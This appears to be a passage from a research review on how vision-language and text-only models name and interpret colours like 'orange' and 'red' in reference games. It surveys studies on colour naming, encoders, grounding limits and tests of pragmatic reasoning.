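
rₜ = (d(gₜ₋₁, b) − d(gₜ, b)) / d(g₀, b).

Here *b* is the box around the target, gₜ is the predicted point of gaze after word *t*, and *d* is the distance from that point to the box. As an invented example, suppose the gaze starts 200 pixels from the box, "man" brings it to 150, and "pink" brings it to 20. "Man" scores 0.25 and "pink" scores 0.65. A word that doesn't move the gaze scores zero, so the speaker has no reason to add it.

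Wright and Suhr compared this with a simpler signal that rewards every word equally if the gaze reaches the target at any point. They also trained speakers with an ordinary listener model that only points to an object. For 800 images, people then listened to the descriptions and clicked on what they thought was the target.

| Speaker | Success | Words | Seconds to find the target |
|---|---|---|---|
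| Molmo before training | 75.2% | 15.4 | 8.2 |
| Gaze, reward for movement | 75.5% | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Gaze, reward for reaching the target | 80.0% | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Ordinary listener, reward for final success | 86.0% | 18.1 | 8.8 |
| People | 92.5% | 3.4 | 3.9 |

Training made descriptions either much shorter or noticeably more successful, depending on the signal used. The paper's summary reports the drop to 4.0 words and the rise to 80.0% together, but they belong to different model speakers. None of the models matched people, who were both briefer and clearer.

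Most of the brevity seems to come from rewarding words one at a time, with or without eye-movement data. When Wright and Suhr had the ordinary listener point again after each word and used the same formula, the speaker used 4.4 words and succeeded 73.9% of the time. But only the speaker trained on gaze movement relied mainly on location, as people do.

In White and colleagues' earlier work, a speaker trained only on whether the listener chose correctly never learned the colour game. In Wright and Suhr's work, the same kind of signal produced the most successful speaker, presumably because Molmo could already describe things. Word-by-word rewards might teach a model to call a patch "orange" beside a red one and "red" beside a yellower one, but Wright and Suhr's speakers described people and objects in photographs. The best of the speakers that gave short descriptions might say only "Bottom-left",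 and it would have to learn to describe colour patches differently because the two partners see them in different orders.

### Correcting a colour in words

In *ColorRef* (Loyola, Hoyos-Idrobo and colleagues, 2026), the listener produces a colour instead of choosing one. A language model, Qwen3-14B, reads a colour name that someone invented, such as "southern lime green", and replies with a colour code. A teacher who knows the recorded colour then gives a correction, such as "Make it more saturated, darker, and more green", and the model tries again. The task uses no images or distractors. In the main experiment, the teacher was a simple program that compared the model's colour with the recorded one and chose up to three corrections.

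Three rounds of correction reduced the average distance between the guessed and recorded colours from 42 to 22 units across 1,000 names, using the plain CIELAB formula. Only 38 of the final guesses came within 5 units. However, each recorded colour is one person's choice, and a name such as "dreamy kiss" hardly has a correct colour.

Loyola and colleagues then looked at single steps and found that the model usually moved in the right direction but often by the wrong amount. Its typical step was 1.1 units for "a little more red", 6.8 for "somewhat more red" and 76.3 for "much more red". The last step is much larger than the distance between the web colours "orangered" and "orange", so a model asked to make an orange much redder may go far past the intended shade.

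Their remedy leaves the model as it is and changes the teacher's wording. They measured the model's typical step *m* for each phrase *q* and direction *d* on a separate set of colours. If the colour still has to move a distance ρ in that direction, the teacher picks

q\* = arg min |m(d, q) − ρ|,

which means the phrase whose typical step is closest to ρ. For a target 24 units redder, a fixed rule would choose "much" and overshoot by about 52 units. The new rule chooses "somewhat" and leaves about 17 units to go. It reduced the average error after one correction from 12.4 to 6.9 units for Qwen3-14B and from 11.1 to 5.9 for another model, Gemma 4 12B. Most of the gain came from large corrections.

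A language model acted as the teacher in only one experiment, in which Qwen3-14B guided another copy of itself. The program supplied the corrections, so the model only had to reword them, not compare the colours. The guess started at an average distance of 39.8 units from the target. One correction in the program's standard wording reduced the distance to 33.8. The model's own wording reduced it to 36.9, or to 34.4 if the model had first seen four examples. Some of the model's messages changed or blurred the direction of the correction. For instance, telling a partner that the guess is darker than the target is a request to make it lighter, but a hasty reader could take it as a request to make it darker.

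Overshooting would matter less in a reference game with patches, because the listener chooses only among the patches shown. A listener who hears "the redder one" needs to know only which way redness increases.

### The test that is missing

There seems to be no published study in which a multimodal model chooses a basic colour word for a chip while distractors are in view, though some studies come close. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to choose a single colour word for a target beside two distractors, using human examples of the same task. In a comparison condition of Tsvilodub and colleagues, a language model had to describe one scene in a way that distinguished it from others. It received the scenes as text that already called the floor "purple" or "red", so it had to decide which colours to mention but not what to call a shade.

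Most of the materials for such a study exist. An experimenter could show a model the 2,524 chips that Gualdoni and Boleda found in more than one display, ask for one word each time, and compare its choices with people's. Since few of those chips lie between orange and red, the experimenter would also need new displays pairing a borderline chip once with a clear red and once with a yellowish orange. The listeners would have to be people. Wang and Rambow's models generally did better with descriptions written by GPT-5.4 than with those written by people, so a model listener could make another model's colour words look clearer than they are.

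## Do the errors come from seeing colours, naming them or training on text?

Reasoning about the speaker helps a listener only if the listener knows roughly how well each word fits each chip. In an earlier worked example, a pragmatic listener who heard "orange" gave the target a probability of 0.69, because "red" suited the distractor better. Suppose a model misjudges how well "red" fits the distractor, giving it an applicability of 0.1 instead of 0.9. With the other numbers unchanged, the same formulas give the target a probability of 0.48, so the listener picks the wrong chip even though its reasoning is correct.

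The errors of multimodal models in the colour game could therefore arise before pragmatics is involved. Junker and colleagues conclude that even expressions made of a few basic colour terms are difficult for the models. Perhaps the models don't separate similar shades as people do, or they distinguish them but attach the words to the wrong ones. Or they may have learned the words largely from text, without the situations in which people used them.

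### How vision encoders represent colour

A language model has little information for telling two patches of colour apart if the vision encoder gives it almost the same numbers for both.

In *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026) tested more than 50 vision encoders against the smallest colour differences that people can see. Around each of 18 reference colours, the colours that people can't tell from the reference fill an ellipse. The researchers sampled 250 colours inside each ellipse and 250 just outside it, then took the 250 that the encoder represented as most similar to the reference. To compare the encoder's 250 with the 250 inside the ellipse, they divided the number of colours in both sets by the number in either, so a perfect match would score 1. The best encoder averaged about 0.22, and Ehab and colleagues conclude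 that current training does not produce human-like colour thresholds.

That conclusion is hard to accept as it stands. A random choice of 250 samples would share about 125 with the human set and score 0.33, but the best encoder's score of 0.22 means it shared only about 90. Taken literally, even this encoder did worse than chance, as if it represented visibly different colours as more alike than indistinguishable ones. The study also concerns finer differences than the colour game, in which Monroe and colleagues used only colours that people could tell apart.

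Categories matter more than thresholds for "orange" and "red". In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) used a model with 86 graded colour categories, based on the same survey as the hue curves of Kadyrgali and colleagues. They ran 330 standard chips through eleven encoders and measured whether chips with similar category memberships also had similar representations.

With flat patches, the correlation was about 0.66 for two encoders trained to fill in missing parts of pictures, but only 0.35 to 0.51 for five trained to match pictures with captions, the kind multimodal models generally use. The gap remained when Igali and Shamoi controlled for ordinary colour distance. In the caption-trained encoders, the match with human categories was good near the input and declined towards the output. Their correlations were higher with shaded spheres (0.44 to 0.56), so flat patches, which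 the colour game uses, may be unlike the images they were trained on.

Caption training also seems to tie colour to objects. A simple classifier using the caption-trained encoders' representations of photographs identified the main object's colour 12 to 14 percentage points more accurately than the background's. The gap was at most two points for the two encoders that had learned to fill in pictures.

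This is the best evidence that multimodal models start with a less human arrangement of colours. But a correlation over all pairs of chips describes the whole arrangement, and a language model may still be able to use a small part of the representation that separates red from orange well. Igali and Shamoi also found that chips of the same category grouped together about equally well in all eleven encoders. *Telling Is Not Seeing* reported that the leading models it tested could put 15 coloured caps in the right order, which they couldn't do if their encoders had lost the differences in hue.

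Some errors come from using the wrong part of the picture. *Telling Is Not Seeing* used separate caps, but *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) examined coloured characters on coloured backgrounds and found that most wrong answers named the colour around the character. In one example, a model labelled a digit green, gave the same answer after the researchers recoloured the digit blue, and changed its answer only when they changed the surroundings. Large patches on a neutral background should cause fewer of these errors, although a model shown three patches in one picture might still confuse neighbouring ones.

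Other errors look like default answers. In *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth* (2026), eight models estimated the colour temperature of a light, a measure in kelvins of how warm or cool it looks. Five of them gave values close to that of daylight whatever the light was. Their average errors were 1,358 to 2,133 kelvins, compared with 715 to 1,056 for the three leading commercial models.

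### Colours for words in a board game

The board game Hues and Cues has a grid of 480 colours, and players match colours to verbal clues. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) tested 316 people and 162 models on 100 words, such as "banana", "winter" and "rage". Each person chose the best colour on the board for 15 randomly selected words. The models were of the CLIP type, which matches pictures with text but can't write answers. Such a model turns the word and each colour into lists of numbers and picks the colour whose list is most similar to the word's.

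People and models chose closely matching colours for "banana", "pumpkin" and "blood". But the models' most frequent choice for "apple", "toad" and "thunderbolt" was the same blue square, which some models also chose for numbers, made-up words and random strings of letters. A model that chooses the same colour for "apple" as for a random string may detect red perfectly well, but its grounding is faulty because it has no firm link between the word and the colour.

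For some kinds of word, the models' choices were outliers less often than individual people's were. For plants, 3% of the choices made by one family of models were outliers relative to people's choices, compared with 13% of individual people's. This doesn't make the models better at judging colours, because a model that always picks the typical answer will rarely be an outlier, whereas people vary. When Alabau-Bosque and colleagues compared each model's five best choices with the human ones, the two differed significantly for roughly 40% to 70% of the words in most categories.

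The player in this study has to find a colour for a clue that is a thing or an idea, whereas the speaker in the colour game can see the shades and needs a word.

### Naming one colour at a time

If a model misnames a chip shown on its own, its handling of distractors can't be the cause. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters this way. The models first had to give one basic word for each of Berlin and Kay's 330 chips.

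For 111 typical chips, the researchers compared the tested models' answers with names that people had given. They had no such data for the full set, so they used NICE and Benavente, two computer models of human colour naming. The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, in which each tested model freely named each of 957 colours 100 times. It shows how many different names a model gave to at least one colour all 100 times.

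| Model | Agreement, 111 typical chips | All 330 chips, NICE | All 330 chips, Benavente | Names with a fully consistent colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4.1V 9B | 100% | 78% | 76% | 24 |
| Molmo 7B | 98% | 82% | 83% | 8 |
| JanusPro 7B | 98% | 81% | 81% | 2 |
| InternVL 8B | 94% | 74% | 70% | 29 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 88% | 64% | 66% | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 65% | 65% | 2 |

The typical chips are part of the full set, so agreement on the other 219, which are less typical and include the borderline ones, must be lower than the figures for all 330. If we assume that the six computer models name the typical chips as people do, they agreed with people on only about 52% to 75% of the rest. So a model can name a good red and a good orange as people do and still differ from the reference on a reddish orange.

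We can't tell how many of these differences are mistakes, because Gomez-Villa and colleagues give no human score for comparison. People are inconsistent about borderline chips and would not match the computer models on every one.

Skill at naming colours is also a poor guide to success in the colour game. JanusPro 7B agreed with people on 98% of the typical chips, yet it picked the right patch only 68% of the time in Junker and colleagues' test. Qwen2-VL 7B did much better in that test, although its successor, Qwen2.5 7B, came last on the typical chips. The Qwen comparison is weaker evidence because it involves two different models, whereas both JanusPro results come from a model of the same name and size. Some of JanusPro's errors as a listener must come from something other than naming, such as difficulty with close shades, keeping track of the patches or the form of the answer.

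### Different vocabularies for the same colours

When the models could name the 957 colours freely, they all used 21 of the same English words, including "red", "orange" and nearby words such as "coral", "peach" and "maroon". These 21 words made up more than 88% of the answers from GLM4.1V and MiniCPM, but only about half of those from Qwen2.5 and JanusPro. Models with larger vocabularies mostly added modifiers, as in "light blue" and "dark blue", and seldom used a separate word such as "crimson". Human speakers in the colour corpus did the same, but mainly when a distractor was close, whereas the models' task had no distractors.

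Two partners who both see well could still make errors if their vocabularies differ. A speaker who calls most warm reds "coral" uses "red" for a narrower range of colours than one who never says "coral". Similarly, a listener who expects modifiers might take plain "orange" to exclude a reddish shade.

Qwen2.5 and JanusPro were also the least consistent, with only two fully consistent names each. Gomez-Villa and colleagues see this as a consequence of a larger vocabulary. But a model that alternates between "orange" and "light orange" counts as inconsistent even if it detects the same colour every time. The researchers also left each model at its default setting for randomness, which may affect some models' answers more than others'.

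In all six models, the colours named "orange" had very similar hues. Yellow was similarly tight, and green was the most spread out. Gomez-Villa and colleagues take this to mean that "orange" has more precise boundaries. A simpler explanation is that orange is a narrow category, as it was in Kadyrgali and colleagues' survey, so two orange chips can't differ much in hue. A model could have a tight range for "orange" and still place its border with "red" differently from people, and Gomez-Villa and colleagues don't report where that border lies.

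The words a model uses depend partly on its language model. Gomez-Villa and colleagues compared four versions of InternVL that had the same vision encoder and training method, but language models of 1, 2, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The share of answers from the common set fell from 73% in the smallest version to 60% in the 8-billion version, then rose to 79% in the largest. "Brown" made up 10% of the smallest version's answers and 3% of the 8-billion version's. The shared encoder can't explain these differences. They are differences in word use, so they don't show that a larger language model names colours more accurately.

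The language of the question matters too. The models shared 22 colour words in Chinese but only six in French, and the French list has *rouge* but no word for orange. Yet orange was, on average, among the five most frequent colours in the French answers, so at least one model must have left out a word that others used often, which kept it off the shared list.

### Names that depend on the object

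Gomez-Villa and colleagues then put the same 957 colours on computer-drawn objects. Qwen2.5 used the common words in 55% of its answers for plain chips and 90% of its answers for objects. InternVL added a modifier such as "light" or "dark" to about 54% of its names for sofas and 6.4% of its names for cubes. This difference may come from shading rather than the kind of object, because a sofa with many folds may show more light and dark areas than a cube. Either way, a model may not use the same vocabulary for objects as it does for plain chips.

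Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, tested the influence of the object more directly by asking how much of it must be a colour before the colour word applies. They took line drawings and coloured in anything from none to all of each object, in small squares. Some objects had their usual colour, such as a red ant, some had an unusual one, such as a blue strawberry, and a third set were plain shapes. They asked 173 people and five models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B) questions of the form "What color is the apple in the image?"

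When an object was entirely white, people never gave its usual colour, and neither did Claude Opus 4.6. The other four models did so in 15% to 25% of cases. When a fifth of an object had its usual colour, all five models named that colour for most objects, but about 70% of people's answers were still "white". For plain shapes, the models' answers were close to people's. People answered the same way for all three kinds of drawing, although in Kubat and colleagues' experiment an object's usual colour influenced how people named an ambiguous shade.

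Nemitz and colleagues also asked people and models for the smallest share of an object that must be red before we can call it red. They then checked whether the people and models followed the rules they had given.

People who answered before seeing the drawings set the threshold for using the colour word at 60% on average, but they switched to it at about 33%. Those who answered afterwards said 52% and had switched at about 26%. Nemitz and colleagues argue that people were trying to follow their rules but overestimated how much of the drawing was coloured. Earlier research puts such overestimates at 10 to 20 percentage points, which would explain much of the 26- or 27-point gap here, but not all of it. People were still consistent, as more than 80% of their answers fit a threshold set at the point where they actually switched.

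The models' rules were less stable. When Qwen3.5-9B stated its rule while viewing a drawing, its threshold rose from 30% for a white object to more than 60% for a fully coloured one. GPT-5's threshold hardly moved. GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases when the object had a strong usual colour. In one answer, it set a threshold of 50% and described an apple as mostly white, but still called it red.

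The errors came mainly from knowledge of the objects' usual colours. Nemitz and colleagues compared objects in their usual colours with shapes that had a similar amount of colour. The models followed their rules less often for the objects, by 5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25 to 32 for the others. People followed theirs 2 points more often for the objects, which could be chance. Misjudging the amount of colour doesn't explain the models' errors, since GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the coloured share of the drawings accurately when asked for it directly.

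The study is about the amount of a colour, not its shade, and its results for plain shapes suggest that knowledge about objects can't explain errors with plain patches. But the results do give a reason to distrust a model's description of how it uses words. A model's answer about where orange ends and red begins may not predict which word it will use for the next chip.

### What text teaches about colour

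Most multimodal models are built on language models that first learned from text alone, so some of their knowledge of colour words may not come from pictures. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues tested how much of the arrangement of colours a text-only model can pick up. They took the 18 most common colour words from a survey of American English speakers and averaged the CIELAB positions of the colour chips that people gave each name. They then compared the distances between these averages with how similarly three models of the time, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, represented the words.

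The two arrangements matched weakly, but better than chance. When the words appeared in controlled sentences, such as "the skirt is red", the rank correlation for BERT's best layer was 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match. Simple counts of which words occur near each other gave 0.11 to 0.17, and an older method that represents each word as one fixed list of numbers gave 0.23. Abdou and colleagues found that warm colours matched better than cool ones, and that "orange" was among the words that matched well.

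Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) repeated the comparison in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, using newer models, five of them text-only, and descriptions in several languages. The match with CIELAB was still weak. It peaked in the early layers and had fallen by about 80% at the model's last layer, just before it predicts the next word. Even so, a simple classifier using one of the early layers could tell warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy.

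Descriptions scored much higher when they contained a basic colour term. For Llama 3.1 8B, the peak score was 0.36 for English descriptions with a basic term, such as "bright red", and 0.09 for others, such as "dull teal". Loyola and colleagues suggest that basic terms anchor a description to a familiar category. Part of the effect may come simply from shared words, such as "green" in "dark green" and "light green". In three of the models, the score for descriptions with a basic term was highest at the first layer, before the model had combined the words.

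A text-only model can learn that orange is more like red than like blue. It can't learn from such similarities which name suits the chip on the screen, because they don't determine which shades each word covers. If everyone moved the border between "red" and "orange" by a few degrees of hue, much of what they write about colours would stay the same. Multimodal models have to learn the border from captioned pictures.

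### A limit on recovering meaning from words

Researchers have long disagreed about whether text is enough to learn meaning. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and reads everything two people write to each other. They argued that it could never learn what the messages mean, because it never sees the world they describe. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) expresses a related idea mathematically and tests it on the colour corpus.

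Let M be the meaning that the speaker intends (here, the colour of the target), U the words and C the context. Cheng and Cotterell use "context" for everything the partners share apart from the words, which in the colour game includes the three chips. They measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options. The uncertainty that remains once we know the words has two parts:

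H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

The first part, H(M | U, C), is the ambiguity that remains when we know both the words and the context. The second, I(M; C | U), is the ambiguity in the words that the context resolves.

Suppose "orange" could mean any of four equally likely shades. A reader who has only the word is left with 2 bits of uncertainty. If the display contains just one of the four shades, the context resolves both bits. If it contains two of them, one bit remains.

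A language model converts the words into internal activations, and a program can try to read the intended colour from these. The activations can't contain more information about the colour than the words did, however large the model is and however much text it has read. A standard result called Fano's inequality then limits how often any guess can be right. If there are k possible meanings, the probability p of a correct guess satisfies

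p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − H₂(p)) / log₂(k − 1),

where H₂(p) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right, which is never more than one bit. With four equally likely shades, the largest p that satisfies this is 0.25, the same as blind guessing. If the words left only one bit of uncertainty, the ceiling would rise to about 0.81. The real limit can be lower, because one bit may mean that two shades are equally likely, and then nobody can be right more than half the time.

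Colours vary continuously, so Cheng and Cotterell count a guess as correct if it lies within a tolerance ε of the target. They choose as many reference points in colour space as will fit at least 2ε apart, and assign every colour to its nearest point. They argue that anyone who guesses the colour to within ε must also get the reference point right, so the limit for guessing the point also applies to guessing the colour.

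This last step works only for colours that lie at the reference points. On a line with points at 0 and 0.4 and a tolerance of 0.2, a target at 0.19 belongs to the first point, but a guess of 0.25, which is well within the tolerance, is nearer to the second. The ceiling for colours is therefore better read as an estimate than as a guarantee. The result for a fixed list of meanings doesn't have this problem. Cheng and Cotterell tested that result on Mandarin subtitles in which speakers often drop the pronoun, and no model exceeded the ceiling of 0.93 for identifying the intended pronoun.

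The colour experiment used 38,975 rounds of the corpus in which the listener had chosen correctly. Three text-only models and three multimodal ones, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, received only the speaker's message. A small network then learned to use each model's activations to predict the target's CIELAB coordinates, rescaled to between 0 and 1. At a tolerance of 0.2, all six models scored below the estimated ceiling of 0.70.

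A tolerance of 0.2 is generous, since a guess halfway between the web colours "orangered" and "orange" would probably count as correct for both. Even so, a reader who has only the words should miss the target's colour in at least three rounds out of ten, even though a person who saw the chips picked the right one in every one of these rounds.

The multimodal models did no better than the limit allows because Cheng and Cotterell gave them the messages without the chips. The models' experience with pictures could therefore help only with what a word usually means. In Junker and colleagues' test, the models received both the message and the three patches, so the ceiling of 0.70 doesn't apply to them. Picking one of three visible patches is also a different task from reconstructing a colour from the message alone. In Cheng and Cotterell's equation, a listener who sees the chips has only the first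 kind of uncertainty, which they assume to be zero in successful rounds.

The theorem also doesn't show that a model trained mostly on text must handle distractors badly once it can see them. Its training data might well contain too few examples of how people's words change with the display, since a caption rarely records what its writer was trying to tell apart. The small networks of Monroe and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues learned to adapt their words to the distractors from roughly 12,000 to 16,000 rounds of displays and messages.

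## What an error shows about pragmatic competence

A model may distinguish the three chips, apply "orange" to roughly the same shades as people do, and still pick the red chip when the speaker says "orange". Perhaps it lacks pragmatic competence and doesn't take into account the other chips or the speaker's likely intentions. Or perhaps it has this competence but the test kept it from showing. Junker and colleagues lean towards the first explanation in their abstract, where they call the context-dependent interpretation of colour words a major challenge for current models. In their discussion, they say more cautiously that the results don't conclusively answer the question in their title.

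### One model, two prompts

The evidence that models lack pragmatic competence is strongest when they take part in the conversation. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, had 89 pairs (two people, two models, or one of each) match pictures of baskets over four rounds. Two people playing such a game usually say less in each round as they build common ground. The models kept giving needlessly long descriptions, and accuracy fell from round to round. But another group, using tangrams, found that pairs of models became almost perfectly accurate and shortened their descriptions when the prompt told them to.

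Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026), who include members of both groups, looked for the cause of the difference in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*. They ran 40 five-round games with baskets, in which two copies of GPT-5.2 or of GPT-5.5 played together. One prompt told the models only to be informative but concise, a general principle in the spirit of Grice. The other told them to keep descriptions as short as possible and shorten them over the rounds. GPT-5.5 used about 710 words per round with the general principle and 76% fewer with the explicit instructions. In the last round with explicit instructions, it still matched 97.5% of the baskets.

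Both sides can cite this result. One side can argue that a model that gives short, clear descriptions when asked has the ability, and that the first prompt did not elicit it. Zeng and colleagues reply that people work out for themselves that they can say less, and that the models failed to do this. The two prompts also differed in other ways, such as the format of the answers, so the instruction to be brief may not explain the whole difference. A model that produces "orange" whatever the distractor is might switch to "red" if the prompt mentioned a partner who has to find the chip, so experimenters should test colour naming with and without that mention.

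The same argument applies to people. Duff and colleagues want to reconcile people's patchy results in reference games with the ease of everyday inference. For example, when a bakery sells a plain apple pie and one with a crumb topping, the baker hands the plain one to a customer who asks for "apple pie". Duff and colleagues conclude that the games measure pragmatic competence only "through the noisy channel of task performance". If that explains people's errors, it may also explain models' errors, although ordinary conversation provides much more evidence of the competence in people than in models.

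### When the best fit is enough

A listener can pass the "orange" item without the pragmatic reasoning it seems to test, which is considering that the distractor has a better name. "Orange" applies to both chips but fits the target better, so the listener only has to pick the most orange chip. With the invented applicabilities from the opening scene, 0.7 for the target and 0.4 for the distractor, a literal listener gives the target a probability of 0.64.

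A correct answer is therefore no evidence that the model reasoned about the speaker. A wrong answer is more informative, because the model could have got the item right by noticing either that the target was the better orange or that the distractor was the better red. A model that picked the distractor apparently noticed neither, unless it favoured the first option. It may have trouble comparing two similar colours, which a listener has to do before pragmatic reasoning can help.

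As a test of reasoning, most of the colour corpus has the same weakness. The base listener of Monroe and colleagues interpreted each message without seeing the chips and still found the target 83% of the time. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) trained another listener on the corpus, which found 83.3% of the targets. A version that added a step of reasoning about the speaker found 83.0%. *Regularized Conventions* (2023) reports good results on the corpus for nearly every listener tested, including the literal one.

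The simpler listener that Jacob and colleagues call literal received all three colours along with the message, so it may have learned some effects of context from the examples. They also estimated how much reasoning about the partner best explained different players' behaviour. Including such reasoning improved the explanation only in the close displays. The least successful pairs seemed entirely literal, while the more successful ones seemed to mix literal behaviour with reasoning about the partner. If people need such reasoning in only a minority of rounds, a model can come close to their overall score without it.

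### When the best fit is wrong

To test whether a listener reasons about the speaker, an experimenter needs displays in which "orange" fits the distractor better than the target, but another word fits the distractor better still and the target poorly. The worked example of the pragmatic listener was such a case. The applicability of "orange" was 0.6 for the target and 0.7 for the distractor, and that of "red" was 0.1 for the target and 0.9 for the distractor.

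Such displays are harder to build than they seem. With two equally costly words and equal priors, the formulas of the Rational Speech Act model reduce to a simple rule. On hearing "orange", the listener should pick the chip with the larger value of

A(orange, chip) / A(red, chip).

In the example, this ratio is 6 for the target and about 0.8 for the distractor. But suppose that the applicabilities of "orange" and "red" to a chip always add up to 1. Then the chip that "orange" fits better always has the larger ratio too, so reasoning never changes the answer. This is roughly what happens with two chips that differ only in how far they lie between red and orange.

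The target therefore has to be a rather poor example of both words. It could be a greyish orange shown beside a vivid reddish orange that people would call either "orange" or "red". The listener must also know that the speaker had only those two words. Otherwise the target might have a better name than either, such as "tan", and the inference would fail.

Each of these displays needs a control in which the distractor has no better name. Suppose the control's distractor also has an applicability of 0.7 for "orange", but only 0.1 for "red". The ratio of the two is 7, so the listener should now pick the distractor. A listener who picks whatever "orange" fits best will choose the distractor in both displays, while one who also considers "red" will switch from the target to the distractor. A listener who prefers the target for some irrelevant reason will pick it both times.

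People can score well on a pragmatic task for irrelevant reasons. In *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task*, Mayn and Demberg (2023) repeated Franke and Degen's game with monsters and robots and asked 57 people to explain their choices. On simple trials, about 27% of the usable explanations gave a reason other than guessing or sound reasoning about what the speaker could have said. Most of these people had picked the creature that looked most like the message, for example because its hat faced the same way. Many of them scored almost perfectly, so their scores alone would have made them look like skilled reasoners.

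Mayn and Demberg then let the speaker refer to every feature, which left no logical reason to prefer the target on simple trials. People who relied on such other reasons still picked it 89% of the time. When the researchers replaced the creatures with plain coloured shapes, only one person mentioned a resemblance. Colour patches should mostly avoid this problem, but a model could still favour a patch because it is more vivid or in a certain position.

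Results can also depend on which word the listener hears. Sikos and colleagues describe an experiment with a green circle, a green square and a blue circle, in which the green circle was the pragmatically correct answer to both "green" and "circle". People chose it 64% of the time when they heard "green" but only 35% of the time for "circle", because the blue circle stood out. An experimenter who tested only "green" would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who tested only "circle".

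A listener could pass the test displays and their controls without carrying out the full chain of reasoning, because a simpler model of the speaker or habits learned from examples could give the same answers. Passing would still show that the unused word affects the listener's interpretation, which the "orange" item cannot show.

### One image and a fixed order of answers

Two objections to Junker and colleagues' test concern its format. It uses a single image and a fixed order of answers, which could lead a model that understands "orange" to give the wrong location.

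Evidence from pictures of objects suggests that their arrangement can affect a model's score a lot. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash transcripts of people describing baskets and dogs, and a grid of numbered pictures. They shuffled the pictures 30 times for each transcript. The middle half of a model's scores typically spanned about 20 percentage points, although the words and pictures were the same each time.

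With thousands of rounds and evenly spread targets, a preference for one position can't raise a model's overall score. It mostly pulls the score towards chance and hides the model's ability, but it can determine the answer to a single item such as "orange". The format can't be the whole explanation for the errors, because the largest Qwen model scored close to people on patches with the same images and list of answers.

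### Overhearers

A third objection is that the models only read other people's conversations. In 1989 Michael Schober and Herbert Clark tested how much taking part in a conversation helps people understand it. One person described cards so that a partner could put them in order, and an overhearer tried to order them too, just by listening. As Wang and colleagues recount, the partners ordered the cards almost perfectly. Overhearers heard every word but got only about 80% right in the first round and about 90% by the fourth. Those who started listening in the third round scored 68–73%, even when they could stop and replay the recording.

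The partner has an advantage over an overhearer because the speaker moves on only after the partner seems to have understood. If a description is unclear, the partner can object or suggest another. An overhearer may understand sooner, later or not at all, and the speaker does not adjust. A model that reads a transcript is in the same position as the overhearer. According to *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026), training on fixed transcripts makes dialogue systems overhearers, which limits what they can learn about when to ask for clarification.

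This objection is weaker for colour patches than for baskets, because most rounds of the colour corpus had only one message, and the listeners in Baumgaertner and colleagues' experiment nearly always understood colour names from speakers they had never talked to. It is stronger for close displays, where an unsure human listener could ask for clarification.

Letting models ask questions has not closed the gap in other games. In Wang and Rambow's study, allowing questions raised accuracy by only a few points. More time to reason made a bigger difference, but only when models could also ask questions. On tangrams, GPT-5.4 improved from 52% to 61% when it could both ask and reason at length. When it had only the description, it stayed at around 50% however much it reasoned. Its errors with a fixed description therefore probably came more from difficulty matching the words to the pictures than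 from too little reasoning.

### What models gain from earlier conversation

Wang and colleagues tested whether models improve, as human overhearers do, when they follow the same two people over several rounds. They used conversations that Calion Lockridge and Susan Brennan had recorded in 2001 but never published, so the models could not have seen them in training. Ten pairs of students had each matched ten dogs and ten baskets in four rounds, without error. Seven models read the transcripts and tried to pick the ten targets, in order, from 13 pictures.

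The three large commercial models got between 46% and 77% right, depending on the round and the pictures, and the open models never exceeded 43%. No model improved consistently as it read more rounds. Giving GPT-4o and the larger Qwen model the correct answers after each round made no significant difference.

The comparison with the students' perfect scores is unfair, because the students could talk to each other. Wang and colleagues did not test human overhearers on these recordings, and Schober and Clark's figure of 80% comes from other materials. The format also made the task harder. When the researchers gave the models one description at a time instead of a whole transcript, accuracy in the first round rose by 13 to 17 points in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, GPT-4o with baskets, the gain was too small to be significant. In some cases, the models could evidently match the description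 but failed to follow the conversation.

*Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models* (Tan, Prystawski and colleagues, November 2025) found much larger benefits from earlier conversation. The study tested four open models on descriptions of 12 tangrams, taken from games between people. Without any earlier conversation, the models did only slightly better than the 8% expected from guessing. After they had read earlier rounds of the same game, the probability they gave to the right picture rose to about 80%, although Qwen2.5-VL's fell again in later rounds.

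Accuracy reached only 30–50% when the researchers replaced the earlier rounds with conversations from other games. It was also low when they kept the rest of the same game but removed earlier descriptions of the picture in question. The models seem to have learned which phrases the players used for each picture, not how those players describe things in general.

The two studies differ in ways that may explain their results. Tan and colleagues gave the models the right answer to every earlier description, and each tangram kept the same letter throughout, so a model could learn which letter went with a phrase without looking at the picture again. Wang and colleagues shuffled the pictures between rounds, which rules out this shortcut. Human readers in Tan and colleagues' study did well from the start, though they were told only whether their own choices were right. The models also tended to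 fail on different descriptions than people did. When the trials came in their original order, the models' accuracy on individual trials correlated with people's at only 0.10 to 0.27, compared with 0.42 between two halves of the human group.

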